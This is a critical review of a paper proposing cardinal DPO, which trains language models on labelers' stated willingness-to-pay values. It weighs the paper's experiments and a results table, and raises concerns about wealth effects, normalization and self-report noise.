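loss = (beta × change in the log-odds of the better response over the worse − w)²

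With a beta of 0.1, a value of 0.2 means that training should multiply the reference policy's odds by e², or about 7.4, and a value of 0.4 means that it should multiply them by e⁴, or about 55. Ordinary DPO counts each pair as one win, whatever its value.

The paper offers two pieces of evidence that Bradley-Terry gaps don't match the stated values, and neither is convincing. The first is that the values don't follow a logistic distribution, but the Bradley-Terry model assumes that distribution for the noise in each choice, not for the true gaps across a data set. The second is that CDPO predicted new values with 56% less squared error than DPO. CDPO trains on squared error and DPO doesn't, so its error could be lower just because its gaps are a better size on average. A comparison of correlations would have been more informative.

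Three training experiments provide better evidence. In the first, labelers chose between two models that differed on three prompts, and each method adjusted a single number that set the mix of the two models. CDPO gave more weight to the model that labelers preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. The researchers piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded a promising one, so the result may somewhat overstate CDPO's advantage.

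In the second experiment, a reward model supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. CDPO, which used the exact score gaps, achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO, which used only which score was higher. This shows that accurate magnitudes are useful, but human labelers can't supply them with that much accuracy.

The third experiment trained the same language model on the real stated values. For each new pair, the researchers checked whether training had favoured the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy.

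| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where training favoured the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the argument, since CDPO was less accurate than DPO on style and somewhat more accurate on substance. But both methods were close to chance overall, so neither learned much about these preferences. The results also changed a lot with beta. At 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred response in 65% of pairs and DPO in 50%, while at 0.25 both did so in only 34%. Together, these results are encouraging but weak evidence that stated values improve a language model.

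### Wealth, comparability and self-report

The proof that willingness to pay finds the best model assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person, but a dollar's worth clearly differs between people. A student with little money might offer $1 for advice that a richer student would buy for $20, even if the first student needs it more. In the earlier Pell Grant example, the students with the most to lose from missing advice could afford the least for it. Raw payments might therefore favour the high-income majority even more than plain choices do.

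*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* reduces this problem by dividing each labeler's values by their standard deviation. If one labeler offers ten times as much as another for every improvement, the division makes their values equal. But it removes real differences in importance when labelers see different kinds of pairs. Suppose one labeler values two style improvements at $1 and $2, and another values two safety improvements at $10 and $20. After the division, both have values of 2 and 4, so the safety improvements count no more than the style improvements. Assigning pairs at random would make this less likely, and having all labelers value some of the same pairs would help detect it.

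The paper treats the goal as one developer's preferences, which avoids the question of how to weigh different people's interests. The labelers stand in for the developer, but they don't always agree about what the developer should want. On a small set of shared pairs, they agreed only about 67% of the time.

Noise in the stated amounts can average out. If an improvement is worth $2 and four people say $0, $1, $3 and $4, the average is still $2, and training on squared error pushes the model's estimate toward that average. By contrast, random errors in choices shrink a Bradley-Terry score gap no matter how many choices a developer collects.

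Consistent errors don't average out. If people overstate every value by the same factor because the money is hypothetical, only the unit changes, and the developer can adjust beta. But if they overstate small improvements more than large ones, the important gaps become too small compared with the rest. People also can't put a price on a difference they don't notice. A labeler who doesn't know that one of two drug doses is dangerous may offer nothing for the safe one, so the developer would need medical experts to value those answers.
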